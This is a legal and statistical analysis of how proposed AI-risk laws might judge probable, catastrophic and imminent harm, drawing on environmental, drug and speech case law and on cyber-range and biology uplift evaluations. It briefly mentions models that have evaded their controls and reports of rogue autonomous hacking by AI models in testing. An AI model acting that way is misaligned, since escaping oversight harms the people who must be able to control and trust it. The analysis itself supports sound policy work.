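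The Court struck down the new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the plurality opinion, which had the most support among the justices who agreed with the result but fell short of a majority. The plurality said OSHA first had to show that it was "at least more likely than not" that the existing limit left workers facing a significant risk, and that OSHA hadn't even tried. The required finding contains both kinds of likelihood. The official must be more than half convinced that a significant risk exists, but a risk can be significant even if any one worker's chance of dying is small.

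Stevens gave two examples to explain "significant". A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly isn't significant. If regularly breathing gasoline vapor that is 2% benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well consider that risk significant. The second probability is a million times the first, and Stevens left everything in between to the agency's judgment. He warned that the requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket". Only two other justices joined that part of the opinion. The plurality also let an agency use cautious assumptions to estimate cancer risks, as long as reputable scientists supported those assumptions.

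*Benzene* doesn't contradict *Ethyl*, since EPA had found a significant risk from lead before it acted. The *Benzene* plurality refused to infer that the current level was dangerous just because no one had shown a safe level. An official could easily make the same kind of inference about AI. Suppose a developer's tests can't rule out that its model would help a novice make a pathogen. That may be a good reason for caution, or for withholding approval under a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act, but it doesn't show that the model poses a catastrophic risk, which the Secretary would have to find under the FRONTIER Act.

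### Lifetime risks and yearly catastrophes

The one-in-a-thousand figure in Benzene is the risk to one person from regular exposure, so it doesn't supply a threshold for the chance that an AI model creates of a catastrophe each year. OSHA has usually calculated that personal risk over a working life of 45 years. The case's other figure, one in a billion, uses a different unit, the risk from a single drink of water. A person who has ten drinks a day for 70 years has about 255,000 drinks, which adds up to a lifetime risk of roughly one in 4,000.

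Suppose a million workers each face a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from a chemical over those 45 years. About a thousand will die, or 22 a year on average. Now suppose an AI model creates a 2% chance each year of an attack that kills a thousand people somewhere in the United States. That averages 20 deaths a year. But the deaths could fall on any of about 340 million people, so an average person's risk over 45 years is only about one in 380,000. Measured by Stevens's example, the model's risk looks trivial and the chemical's is significant, even though their average yearly death tolls are almost the same.

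The chance of at least one such attack in those 45 years is about 60%. This figure and the 1-in-380,000 figure describe the same model.

The pattern of deaths differs too. The workers die one at a time, and with a million of them exposed, the total will almost certainly be close to a thousand. With the model, nobody dies in most years, and then a thousand people die at once. The FRONTIER Act counts only casualties from a single incident, so the workers' deaths would not qualify as a catastrophe, however many there were. The relevant probability under that law is the probability of the event, and Benzene provides no threshold for it. An official who cites one in a thousand as the threshold has failed to convert individual risk into the probability of the event, and a developer who cites one in 380,000 to show that the risk is negligible has made the same mistake in the other direction.

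### Would any imagined catastrophe do?

If severity can make up for improbability, someone who wants to stop a model seems to need only to describe a terrible enough harm. By the arithmetic above, a one-in-320-million chance of human extinction would be enough, and no developer can prove that its model's chance is lower than that. The floor in the *Ethyl* footnote helps only when someone can estimate the probability well enough to say that it falls below it.

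The best reply is that a finding depends on the evidence for an estimate as well as on how high the estimate is. Suppose two analysts each put the yearly chance of a deadly attack at 1%. One has studied past attacks, tested what the model adds to an attacker's abilities and looked at how often people get around its safeguards. The other has no evidence either way and chose 1% because it sounded cautious. Only the first analyst has given an official something to rely on. With the reactor accident, by contrast, the problem was the low probability itself.

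European judges have stated the requirement of support explicitly. In 1998 the Council of the European Union, which represents the member governments, withdrew its authorization of virginiamycin, a Pfizer antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. The Council acted because resistant bacteria might spread from animals to people and make related medicines useless, although the EU's own scientific committee had advised that there was no immediate risk. Pfizer sued, and in *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (T-13/99, 2002) the Court of First Instance, now the General Court, rejected all of its claims, according to a case summary from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP).

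In *Pfizer*, the court held that regulators can act without conclusive evidence that a risk is real, but may not take "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture" (quoted in the case commentary *Precautionary Principle*). They first need a scientific assessment of how probable and how serious the harm would be. The Council had one, and it could depart from its committee's conclusion because it gave scientific reasons. The AI Act's phrase "serious and substantiated concern" fits this approach well. If courts interpret the phrase in line with *Pfizer*, the European Commission could ask a provider for mitigation measures without proving that harm will follow, but not on the basis of conjecture alone.

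A finding of danger needs support, but that support need not include an earlier catastrophe. Ethyl Corporation had pointed out that plagues and storms are known to kill people, while no one had seen a disaster from lead in exhaust. The D.C. Circuit answered that the lack of a past disaster was to be expected with a new threat, and that Congress had meant to spare the public from one. EPA instead had evidence for separate steps leading to harm, such as how much lead was in the air and whether people absorbed it.

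The judges disagreed more about the quality of that evidence than about the legal test. In a dissent joined by two colleagues, Judge Malcolm Wilkey assumed for the sake of argument that EPA had the right test, but still found the evidence inadequate. A large study of seven cities had shown little connection between lead in the air and lead in people's blood. EPA discounted it because the researchers hadn't adequately accounted for lead from other sources. Wilkey replied that the studies EPA preferred had the same flaw. The majority thought EPA had treated the evidence consistently, because EPA compared people within one metropolitan area and could assume their diets were similar. Wilkey's objection would also apply to AI tests. Suppose a study of students finds little uplift. An official who dismisses it because the participants were students can't then rely on another study of students that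 found a lot.

The distinction between probability and support is harder to draw when experts disagree. Suppose five equally credible experts put the yearly chance of an attack at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 4% and 10%, and that a risk must be at least 1% to count as material. The average is almost 3%, so an official who averages the estimates would find a material risk. But three of the five estimates are below 1%, so an official who asks, as the Benzene plurality did, whether the risk is more likely than not large enough would have to answer no.

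A decision theorist would say that the official should use the average because it is the official's best estimate of the chance of an attack. That is right for a bet on whether an attack will happen, but nearly all of the average comes from the two highest estimates. A court would want to know what those two experts had seen that the others hadn't before letting their estimates decide the case. If they had seen nothing more, the 3% is not much better than the cautious analyst's 1%.

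### The repeal of the greenhouse-gas finding

The most important finding made under this line of law came in 2009 and no longer stands. EPA found that six greenhouse gases, taken together, endanger public health and welfare and that vehicles contribute to the problem. The finding followed *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act covers greenhouse gases and that whether they endanger people is a scientific judgment. Industry groups and states objected that EPA hadn't quantified the danger, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the finding in 2012. It repeated the passage from *Ethyl* on probability and severity and held that EPA didn't need to give a precise number.

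EPA withdrew the finding in February 2026. *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026) reported that the repeal didn't attack climate science. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) concludes that the agency has no authority to regulate vehicles in response to global climate change, and that doing so would be futile anyway. EPA declined to make a new finding on whether the gases are dangerous. Its central argument is that the vehicle provision covers only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. If the courts accept that argument and go no further, they will have decided which air pollution the provision covers without addressing how probable a harm must be.

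EPA also claimed that the causal links in climate change are "too uncertain, conjectural, remote, and convoluted by intervening and confounding factors" (quoted in Kranz, Jenks and Dewey 2026, *Eliminating the Foundation*, a Harvard analysis critical of the repeal). Almost any forecast of AI misuse includes an intervening factor, because someone has to decide to commit the crime. If a court adopted EPA's reading, developers would have a useful precedent, though they would still have to explain why it applied to bills written specifically with malicious users in mind.

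EPA also now considers the emissions of new American vehicles by themselves and calls their effect too small to count. By its modeling, even all of the country's vehicles, new and old, would add only 0.037°C of warming and 1.4 centimeters of sea-level rise by 2100. In *Ethyl*, manufacturers had likewise wanted EPA to judge lead additives "in and of themselves", but the court refused because the total amount of lead from every source determines whether a child is poisoned. A developer could make the manufacturers' argument about its model. If attackers can choose among ten capable models, each company can correctly say that removing its own would hardly change the danger. The FRONTIER Act leaves some room for this argument, since it requires that a model "materially contribute" to the harm.

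Kranz and colleagues argue that the Supreme Court rejected much of EPA's reasoning in 2007, including the idea that a small step is worthless because it can't solve the whole problem. They also criticize EPA for considering the cost and effectiveness of regulation when deciding whether a danger exists, since the Court had treated these as questions for a later stage. They have the stronger case on the wording of the statute and the 2007 decision. EPA answers that more recent Supreme Court rulings have changed how judges must read such statutes. One of them, *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), ended judicial deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. *Loper Bright* does little to weaken *Ethyl*, because the judges in *Ethyl* concluded for themselves that EPA's reading was correct, though they said they would have deferred to EPA if necessary.

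The courts have not decided any of this yet. *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026) reports that a coalition including Massachusetts and California challenged the repeal on March 19 and that the case was still pending on November 19, 2026. *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* (Chemnick, 2026) reported in June that environmental and health groups had also objected to the procedure EPA followed. In late July, many of the challengers asked the court to pause the case because EPA had replaced the analysis behind its futility argument after the public commented on an earlier one, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026). That blog post supports the repeal and mocks the request.

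Lawyers can keep citing the older decisions on probability and severity until a court rules. If EPA wins on its argument about cost, developers will probably try to extend it to AI and insist that an official weigh what the public would lose without a model before finding the model dangerous. The July FRONTIER bill keeps that comparison out of the Secretary's finding only by not mentioning it, so a sentence excluding it would be safer.

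## What makes a harm imminent

A danger can be probable and grave without being imminent. American law uses "imminent" in at least three senses, which a cracked dam can illustrate. On the injury reading, the harm is imminent only when the dam is about to give way. On the threat reading, the crack is enough, even if the dam might hold for ten years. On the procedural reading, the harm is imminent if the dam will probably fail before the ordinary process for closing it can finish.

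Suppose engineers expect the dam to fail in about 18 months. On the procedural reading, the harm is imminent if the licensing case takes two years but not if it takes two months, even though the dam is the same. However long the case takes, the crack makes the harm imminent on the threat reading, but the harm is not imminent on the injury reading.

### Pesticides and the length of a hearing

A company needs a registration from EPA to sell a pesticide in the United States. EPA can cancel the registration, but the company can demand a hearing that takes a year or more. Congress therefore let EPA suspend a product in the meantime to prevent an "imminent hazard". In 1970 the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, asked EPA to suspend aldrin and dieldrin, two insecticides that had raised cancer concerns in animal tests. EPA started cancellation proceedings but saw no immediate threat and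 refused to suspend them.

In *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1972), Judge Harold Leventhal of the D.C. Circuit sent the matter back to EPA for a fuller explanation. He warned against limiting "imminent hazard" to "a concept of crisis" and adopted the procedural reading, under which serious harm need only be substantially likely during the year or two that proceedings take. He also accepted that a pesticide's long-term danger could justify cancelling its registration even if its short-term danger did not justify suspending it.

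EPA refused again that December, then suspended both chemicals in October 1974. Shell, the only American manufacturer, complained that the agency had already known about the tumors in mice when it refused to suspend them. Leventhal (1975), in *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc., and National Audubon Society v. Environmental Protection Agency*, upheld the suspension. EPA had some new evidence, including more dieldrin in major foods than it had expected. Its other reasons were about timing: the cancellation hearings were dragging on, and Shell was threatening to make more of the chemicals for the 1975 season.

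Cancer usually takes years to develop, so hardly anyone who ate contaminated food in 1975 would have fallen ill before the hearings ended. The court still found serious harm substantially likely. Leventhal didn't say so explicitly, but evidently only the exposure, which nobody could undo afterward, had to happen during the proceedings.

EPA lost a later case, over the weedkiller dinoseb, largely because the timing of spraying didn't justify skipping a hearing. Preliminary studies suggested that dinoseb could cause birth defects and make men sterile, and in October 1986 the agency issued an emergency order, which takes effect before any hearing. Its main reason for haste was the autumn spraying of potatoes. Judge Alex Kozinski pointed out in *Love v. Thomas* (1988) that farmers had finished that spraying by the time EPA published the order. A suspension hearing would have taken about four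 months, and pea and raspberry growers in the Pacific Northwest wouldn't spray until March or April. EPA had also given its staff two weeks to estimate the losses from going without dinoseb for nearly a hundred crops, and they didn't get to raspberries. The Ninth Circuit held that the emergency order was arbitrary.

The court did not hold that dinoseb was safe. EPA canceled the registrations through the ordinary process in June 1988, and the same court affirmed the cancellation order in *Northwest Food Processors Association v. Reilly* (1989).

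EPA's 2024 emergency suspension of pesticides containing DCPA, a weedkiller used on crops such as broccoli and onions, was its first in almost 40 years, according to Crowell & Moring's *EPA's First Emergency Suspension in Nearly 40 Years Targets Pesticides Containing DCPA*. In EPA's *Pesticides; Emergency Order Suspending the Registrations of All Pesticide Products* (2024), the agency estimated that cancellation would take at least 18 months and a suspension hearing about four. To skip the hearing, EPA therefore had to find that serious harm was substantially likely within those four months.

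A 2022 study submitted by the manufacturer, AMVAC, showed that DCPA disturbed thyroid hormones in fetal rats at a daily dose of 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight. EPA estimated that some workers handling the product were getting as much as 2.42 milligrams per kilogram. In a human fetus, such a disturbance can permanently impair brain development, though the damage may not be obvious at birth. Growers used DCPA all year on some crops, so EPA concluded that harmful exposures were probably already happening. AMVAC had promised to stop selling the product, but EPA could not enforce the promise, and growers still had stocks.

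Other agencies also measure imminence against the length of their procedures. *Imminent hazards*, a rule from PHMSA, the federal agency that regulates hazardous cargo, covers deaths and serious injuries that are substantially likely to occur before a formal proceeding can end. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Imminent hazard to the public health* (1977), a rule on food and drugs, covers dangers that should not continue while a hearing is held.

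The procedural reading has the odd effect that more harms count as imminent when an agency's ordinary process is slower. It is also hard to apply to the FRONTIER Act, because the emergency procedure is the only way to restrict a model on this ground, which leaves no ordinary proceeding to measure against. A court might use the 45 days that a provisional order can last, which would be far more demanding than the 18 months EPA used for DCPA.

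### Hazardous waste and threats that already exist

The threat reading is clearest in cases under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the main federal law on hazardous waste. It lets citizens sue over waste that "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment. KFC Western spent $211,000 removing oil-soaked soil from a site in Los Angeles and sued the former owners for the money three years later. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western, Inc.* (1996), a unanimous Supreme Court ruled that the law requires "a threat which is present now". The injury may come later, but the law doesn't cover a danger that someone has already removed.

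A chemical plant that Mallinckrodt once owned put tons of mercury into Maine's Penobscot River. An expert for two environmental groups thought serious harm downstream was "highly likely" but admitted that he hadn't done the research to be sure. In *Maine People's Alliance and Natural Resources Defense Council v. Mallinckrodt, Inc.* (2006), Judge Bruce Selya held that a reasonable prospect of a serious, near-term threat was enough. As an example, he said that a carcinogen released today is a near-term threat even if it may not cause cancer for twenty years. As a remedy, Mallinckrodt had to pay for a study of whether the mercury was doing harm, including about $4 million of laboratory work.

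Selya relied heavily on the word "may". Congress had changed "is presenting" to "may present" in a companion provision in 1980, and he read this as a deliberate loosening. He also distinguished the waste law from older laws that Congress had labeled as emergency powers. The U.S. House of Representatives bill doesn't use "may" in defining imminent catastrophic risk. It requires the risk to be "present or impending", and its power to halt models is an emergency power. A developer could cite both differences to argue that the bill requires firmer evidence than waste law does. The differences don't help the developer much on timing, since the bill's timing words describe the risk and not the injury.

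Even the lenient standard has limits. The trial judge in the Maine case held that mercury in the riverbed wasn't enough by itself, and looked for evidence that microbes were turning it into a more toxic form that was moving up the food chain. The Tenth Circuit (2010) rejected a claim about de-icing fluid at Denver's airport because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the fluid might present an imminent danger to health.

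### Controlled substances and the cost of waiting

Congress chose stricter wording for pharmacies. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can suspend a pharmacy's registration before a hearing if it finds an "imminent danger to the public health or safety", which the *Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act* of 2016 defined as "a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat" that death, serious bodily harm or drug abuse will occur without an immediate suspension. So the DEA has to show that the threat is close and that waiting for a hearing would make a difference. A year later, the National Law Review described a heated debate over the Act among lawmakers, police, industry and health advocates.

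Oak Hill Hometown Pharmacy in West Virginia filled prescriptions for Subutex, an opioid used to treat addiction. The DEA noticed that patients traveled long distances and nearly always paid cash, and it suspended the pharmacy in August 2019. In *Oak Hill Hometown Pharmacy v. Dhillon* (2019), a federal judge dissolved the suspension order. The DEA had not identified a single patient who had abused or resold the drug, and the shortage of local clinics gave an innocent explanation for the travel. The judge held that an "unquantified risk of illegal drug use" is not an imminent danger. An official who had a model's high uplift score but no evidence about how people use the model would be in a similar position to the DEA under this definition.

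The government's delay can also weaken its case that a harm is imminent. In *Adya LLC v. U.S. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2026), a federal judge partly blocked the suspension of a Florida pharmacy. The DEA had finished investigating more than four months before it acted, and it never explained why it waited that long if the danger was imminent. EPA took longer with DCPA, issuing its emergency order about 15 months after it assessed workers' exposure. But it spent much of that time discussing safeguards with AMVAC, and it explained in the order why they weren't enough. Officials who want time to check an alarming evaluation should likewise write down what they are checking and why they can't do it faster.

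An AI law that copied the 2016 definition would be harder to satisfy than the drug law. Drug abuse counts as a harm under the drug law, and one illegal sale can lead to it the same day. The FRONTIER Act counts only catastrophes, which an attacker may need months to prepare.

### The stricter standard for speech

Courts use the injury reading mainly when the government wants to punish or prevent speech. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed a Ku Klux Klan leader's conviction and held that a state may punish someone for advocating crime only if the speaker is trying to produce "imminent lawless action" and is likely to succeed. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Court ruled for a protester who had said that the crowd would take the street later, because he had at most advocated lawbreaking at some indefinite time.

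Preventing publication is at least as hard. In 1971 the government tried to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and lost 6–3 in the Supreme Court. Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice Byron White, thought the government had to show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

Eight years later, in *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government met that test in a trial court. The magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on how hydrogen bombs work. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article probably wouldn't let anyone build a bomb at home, since a bomb takes a large industrial base, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country get one sooner. Any such bomb was probably years away. Warren blocked publication anyway because wrongly allowing it could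 lead to nuclear war, which he considered far worse than the injury to free speech from wrongly blocking it.

The dispute resembled one over uplift, because the article offered help to someone who would still have most of the work to do. The case is a weak precedent, though. Warren's ruling was preliminary, and he relied partly on a statute that specifically allowed injunctions against disclosing nuclear weapons data. He also interpreted "immediate" so broadly that it meant little more than "irreversible". No appeals court ruled on his reasoning, because the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

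These cases matter for AI only if restricting a model restricts speech. No federal appeals court appears to have decided whether a model's outputs or its weights (the numbers it learns in training, which are needed to run it) are speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal trial judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

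The closest appellate decisions are about ordinary software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The Second Circuit agreed in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) that code can be speech. But it upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

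Weights are more like the DVD program than an essay, because people run them and almost nobody can read them. If courts follow *Corley*, the government would have to show that its order serves a substantial interest and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary. An order aimed at a danger that exists now but develops slowly could probably meet that test. If courts treat a ban on releasing weights as a ban on publication, the government would have to meet something close to Stewart's standard, and an evaluation showing that the model helps novices would rarely be enough. If weights and outputs aren't speech at all, courts would apply only the statute's own definition of imminence. Because the FRONTIER Act lets developers bring constitutional claims to court before a final order, a developer has good reason to raise free speech early even if it expects to lose.

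### Four models

The earlier example was a model that helps novices make a dangerous pathogen, where an attempt would take two years of laboratory work. The table applies the three readings to that model in three situations, and to a weaker model whose successor may have the same ability.

| Situation | Injury about to occur? | Threat exists now? | Serious harm likely before proceedings end? |
|---|---|---|---|
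| The developer will publish the weights in three weeks | No | Not yet, but it is impending | Yes, if the irreversible release is what counts |
| The model runs on the developer's servers, and users know how to get past a safeguard | Only if someone is close to an attack | Yes | Depends on how long the repair takes |
| Only the developer's staff use the model | No | Only if there is a route to the outside | Usually not |
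| The current model is harmless, but experts expect its successor to be dangerous | No | No | Not from the current model |

Releasing a model's weights is the hardest case because nobody can recall the copies. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, and EPA could forbid growers to use the DCPA they had already bought, but an order against thousands of anonymous downloaders would achieve little. The release date is therefore the one that matters to an official, even if an attack is two years further off. The 1975 aldrin decision supports this approach, since the exposure was irreversible and the illness came later. The FRONTIER Act also lists the release of weights as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment.

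A developer would object that a carcinogen causes harm on its own, while published weights cause no harm until someone decides to attack and succeeds. The police or a company that sells synthetic DNA may stop that person first. This is a good reason to doubt that a catastrophe will follow, and the official must still show a material risk of one. It is a weaker reason for the official to wait before acting, because the developer cannot add a safeguard or withdraw access after the release. A short postponement is also much easier to reverse than a release, though it becomes harder to defend each time the Secretary renews it.

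When users can get past a safeguard on a hosted model, the threat is already present and lasts until the developer fixes the safeguard. If the developer can do that in two days, an order that takes a week to prepare would come too late, and by the reasoning in *Meghrig* a danger that has ended can't justify one. A promise to fix the problem carries less weight than a completed fix. EPA gave AMVAC's promise little weight because the company could resume sales at any time, so a developer that wants to avoid an order should offer a commitment the government can enforce.

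A model that only staff use can still fall under the FRONTIER Act, because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it. But if the company is well protected, a model's dangerous knowledge alone doesn't make harm imminent. The official also needs evidence of a route out, such as weak protection against theft, or a model with internet access that has already evaded its controls. Whitford (2026) wrote in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* that rogue activity by OpenAI and Anthropic models had left lawmakers to deal with serious incidents in testing and training that don't pose an imminent catastrophic risk. Such an incident can show that a route exists, but the official would still have to show that something catastrophic could follow from it.

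Fear of a successor model doesn't justify restricting the current one under any of the three readings. Shell's plans for 1975 counted against it because scientists had already tested the chemicals it planned to make, but nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Once training is under way, the developer can test intermediate versions, and an official could try to restrict the successor. But the bill covers only a model that "was trained" above the compute threshold, so a partly trained model may not qualify until it passes that threshold.

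### Where the date comes from

A capability test does not indicate when harm would occur. A model that solves 60% of a set of virology problems in March will solve about 60% of them in December, whether it runs on a disconnected computer or millions of people use it. EPA had the same difficulty with its studies of rats and mice, and had to work out the timing from spraying seasons, production plans and the length of hearings.

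Whether harm from an AI model is imminent depends largely on who can use the model. Two models with identical evaluation scores may pose very different threats if one is limited to ten vetted researchers and the other is open to anyone with a credit card. An official would want to know how many people have access, whether the developer checks who they are, and whether instructions for getting past the safeguards are already public.

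Observed attempts are the best evidence that an injury is close. A developer's logs might show one user working through the steps of a dangerous protocol over several weeks, and police might find that the same person had bought equipment. A lack of observed attempts is informative only if someone could have seen them, so it means little once people run the model's weights on their own computers.

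Officials also need to know how long a response would take, including by people outside the government. Suppose a model can find a flaw in hospital software, criminals will probably have an equally capable model in four months, and hospitals need six months to install a fix. The attacks are months away, but any delay now leaves more hospitals exposed when the attacks begin. If a harm counts as imminent only when the injury itself is close, an official would have to wait, which is a strong reason not to use that reading for dangers that take a long time to defend against.

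A release schedule can almost by itself determine whether a harm is imminent. For example, a developer might announce on June 1 that it will publish a model's weights on June 30. If repeating the key test takes 14 days, the developer needs 7 days to reply to the results, and the agency needs 10 days to write its finding, an official who completes every step will finish after the release. If the developer makes an enforceable commitment to wait until September, the official has time for all three steps and can no longer justify skipping any of them on the basis of the same test score.

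## What success rates and uplift scores establish

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, measures hacking ability partly on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks built with a chain of weaknesses leading to a target. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step range called The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. That is a 60% success rate, but with only ten attempts, a model with a true rate of 40% or 80% could easily have got the same score.

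A 95% interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The method used to calculate it produces intervals that contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. The table gives the intervals for four results. The last comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test of a Chinese model.

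| Model and range | Solved | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Kimi K3, The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |

Each interval covers only chance variation between repeated attempts at one network. A different network could be much easier or harder for the same model, and more attempts at The Last Ones wouldn't show whether it is.

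Small samples can still support a comparison. The most capable models that UK AISI and CAISI cite solved The Last Ones 6 and 7 times out of 10, while Kimi K3 solved it once in 10. If Kimi K3 were as good as the model that solved it 6 times, a gap that large would appear about 6% of the time. Other results make luck an unlikely explanation. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best models achieved it on an average of 20.

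One success in ten was also enough to show that Kimi K3 can do the task, since no model gets through 32 steps by chance. The two institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone gives it a way in. They noted that the range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. An official could rely on their conclusion as evidence that the model has this ability, but not as an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed.

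A score of zero can't prove that a model lacks an ability. If the true success rate were 3%, the chance of 100 failures in a row would be 0.97^100, or about 5%, so a rate near 3% would still be possible. When every attempt fails, the upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. Kimi K3 scored 0 out of 41, so a true rate of about 7% remains possible. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 attempts, all of them failures.

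### Repeated attempts and larger budgets

If a model breaks into a network in 5% of tries and the tries are independent, its chance of getting in at least once in 50 tries is about 92% (1 − 0.95^50). Suppose instead that the model always breaks into one network in twenty and never into the others. Its average is still 5%, but an attacker who tries the same hospital 50 times has only a 5% chance of getting in. An attacker who tries 50 different hospitals has about a 92% chance of getting into at least one. An official therefore needs to know how the successes were spread across tasks, as well as the average.

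Testers sometimes report the best of several attempts, which can make a model look much stronger. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (the report a developer publishes with a new model), Anthropic reported an average score of 0.45 on a set of unusual biology questions, and 0.81 when it counted only the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic thought the average was the fairer measure, because an attacker couldn't tell which of the 30 answers was right. For hacking, the best of many attempts is often the more relevant figure, because a hacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked.

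A success rate also depends on how much computing the testers allow. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges. Performance rose by roughly the same amount each time the computing budget was multiplied by a fixed factor, with no sign of a plateau. Kimi K3's one success came within a limit of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and an attacker willing to pay for more might succeed more often.

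### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that it completes at a set success rate. UK AISI timed experts on more than a third of its narrow cyber tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then used the models' success rates to calculate the length of task each could complete 80% of the time.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. This means it should complete about four in five tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resemble those in the test. The 16 minutes is the expert's working time, not the model's, and the model may still solve some tasks that take an expert several hours.

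The test is now almost too easy to measure newer models. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the results show that its time horizon is long but reveal little about the upper limit. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that UK AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

Forecasts from time horizons are even less certain. UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, then revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026. In a year, the horizon would grow about 2.8-fold at the older rate and about 5.9-fold at the newer one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI cautions that its fitted curve isn't a prediction.

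Scores are more useful for comparing models at a given time. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, the strongest downloadable model it had tested by June 2026, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in hacking ability. An official judging how soon criminals could run a model with a given capability on their own computers would learn more from that gap than from any single model's time horizon.

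### Grades from experts

Some answers are too complicated for a computer to check, so experts grade them. Anthropic had outside experts grade Claude Opus 4's answers to 33 questions about biological weapons. The model did better than human experts on 17 questions, well short of the company's threshold of 27. But Anthropic considered the result unreliable because it depended on human grading.

Experts can also rate how much a model helped them. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports ratings on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insights of a world-leading specialist). The median rating from biology experts was 2. Two chemistry experts rated the model 3, comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third rated it 0. The average of these three ratings is 2, which none of the chemistry experts gave. Their reasons would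 be more useful to an official than the average, especially if the expert who gave the low rating had asked the model harder questions.

Such ratings are informed opinions about uplift. To measure it, testers need people who attempt the same task without the model.

### The arithmetic of an uplift trial

A randomized trial assigns people at random to work with or without the model, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. Suppose 25 of 40 people complete a task with the model and 10 of 40 complete it without the model. The success rates are 62.5% and 25%, so the absolute uplift is 37.5 percentage points and the relative uplift is 2.5 times.

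The standard error measures how much a result would vary from one trial to the next. For the difference, it is √(0.625 × 0.375/40 + 0.25 × 0.75/40), or about 10.3 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of roughly 17 to 58 points. For the ratio, statisticians use the logarithm, which has a standard error of √(1/25 − 1/40 + 1/10 − 1/40) = 0.3. Converting back gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.4 to 4.5.

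Suppose a regulation applies to any model that at least doubles novices' success. The interval includes ratios below 2, so a scientist wouldn't say the trial had established a doubling at the usual 95% level. But if an official has no other evidence, the same figures imply about a 77% probability that the true ratio is above 2. That meets the preponderance standard, so the official could find that the model at least doubles novices' success.

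Relative uplift is easy to misread without the rates behind it. A rise from 0.4% to 1% is also a 2.5-fold increase, but it adds fewer than one success per hundred people. The odds ratio causes further confusion. Odds are successes divided by failures, so in the example they are 25/15 with the model and 10/30 without it. The odds ratio is therefore 5, twice the relative uplift.

This confusion appears in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a trial of novices on written and computer-based biology tasks. The paper describes novices with a model as 4.16 times more accurate, but that number is an odds ratio, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a relative uplift of about 3.4 times and an absolute uplift of about 12 percentage points. The effect is large on any of these measures, but if an official wrote "4.16 times as likely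 to succeed" in a finding, the developer could easily challenge the error on appeal.

### Anthropic's planning trial

For the Claude Opus 4 system card, Anthropic ran a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of criteria.

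The group without Claude scored 25% ± 13% on average, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%. Anthropic reported this difference as an uplift of 2.53 times. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, produced an uplift of 1.70 times.

These percentages are average grades, so they don't mean that 63% of the people with Claude produced a workable plan. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, so both groups would have scored zero if the trial had counted only plans without such failures.

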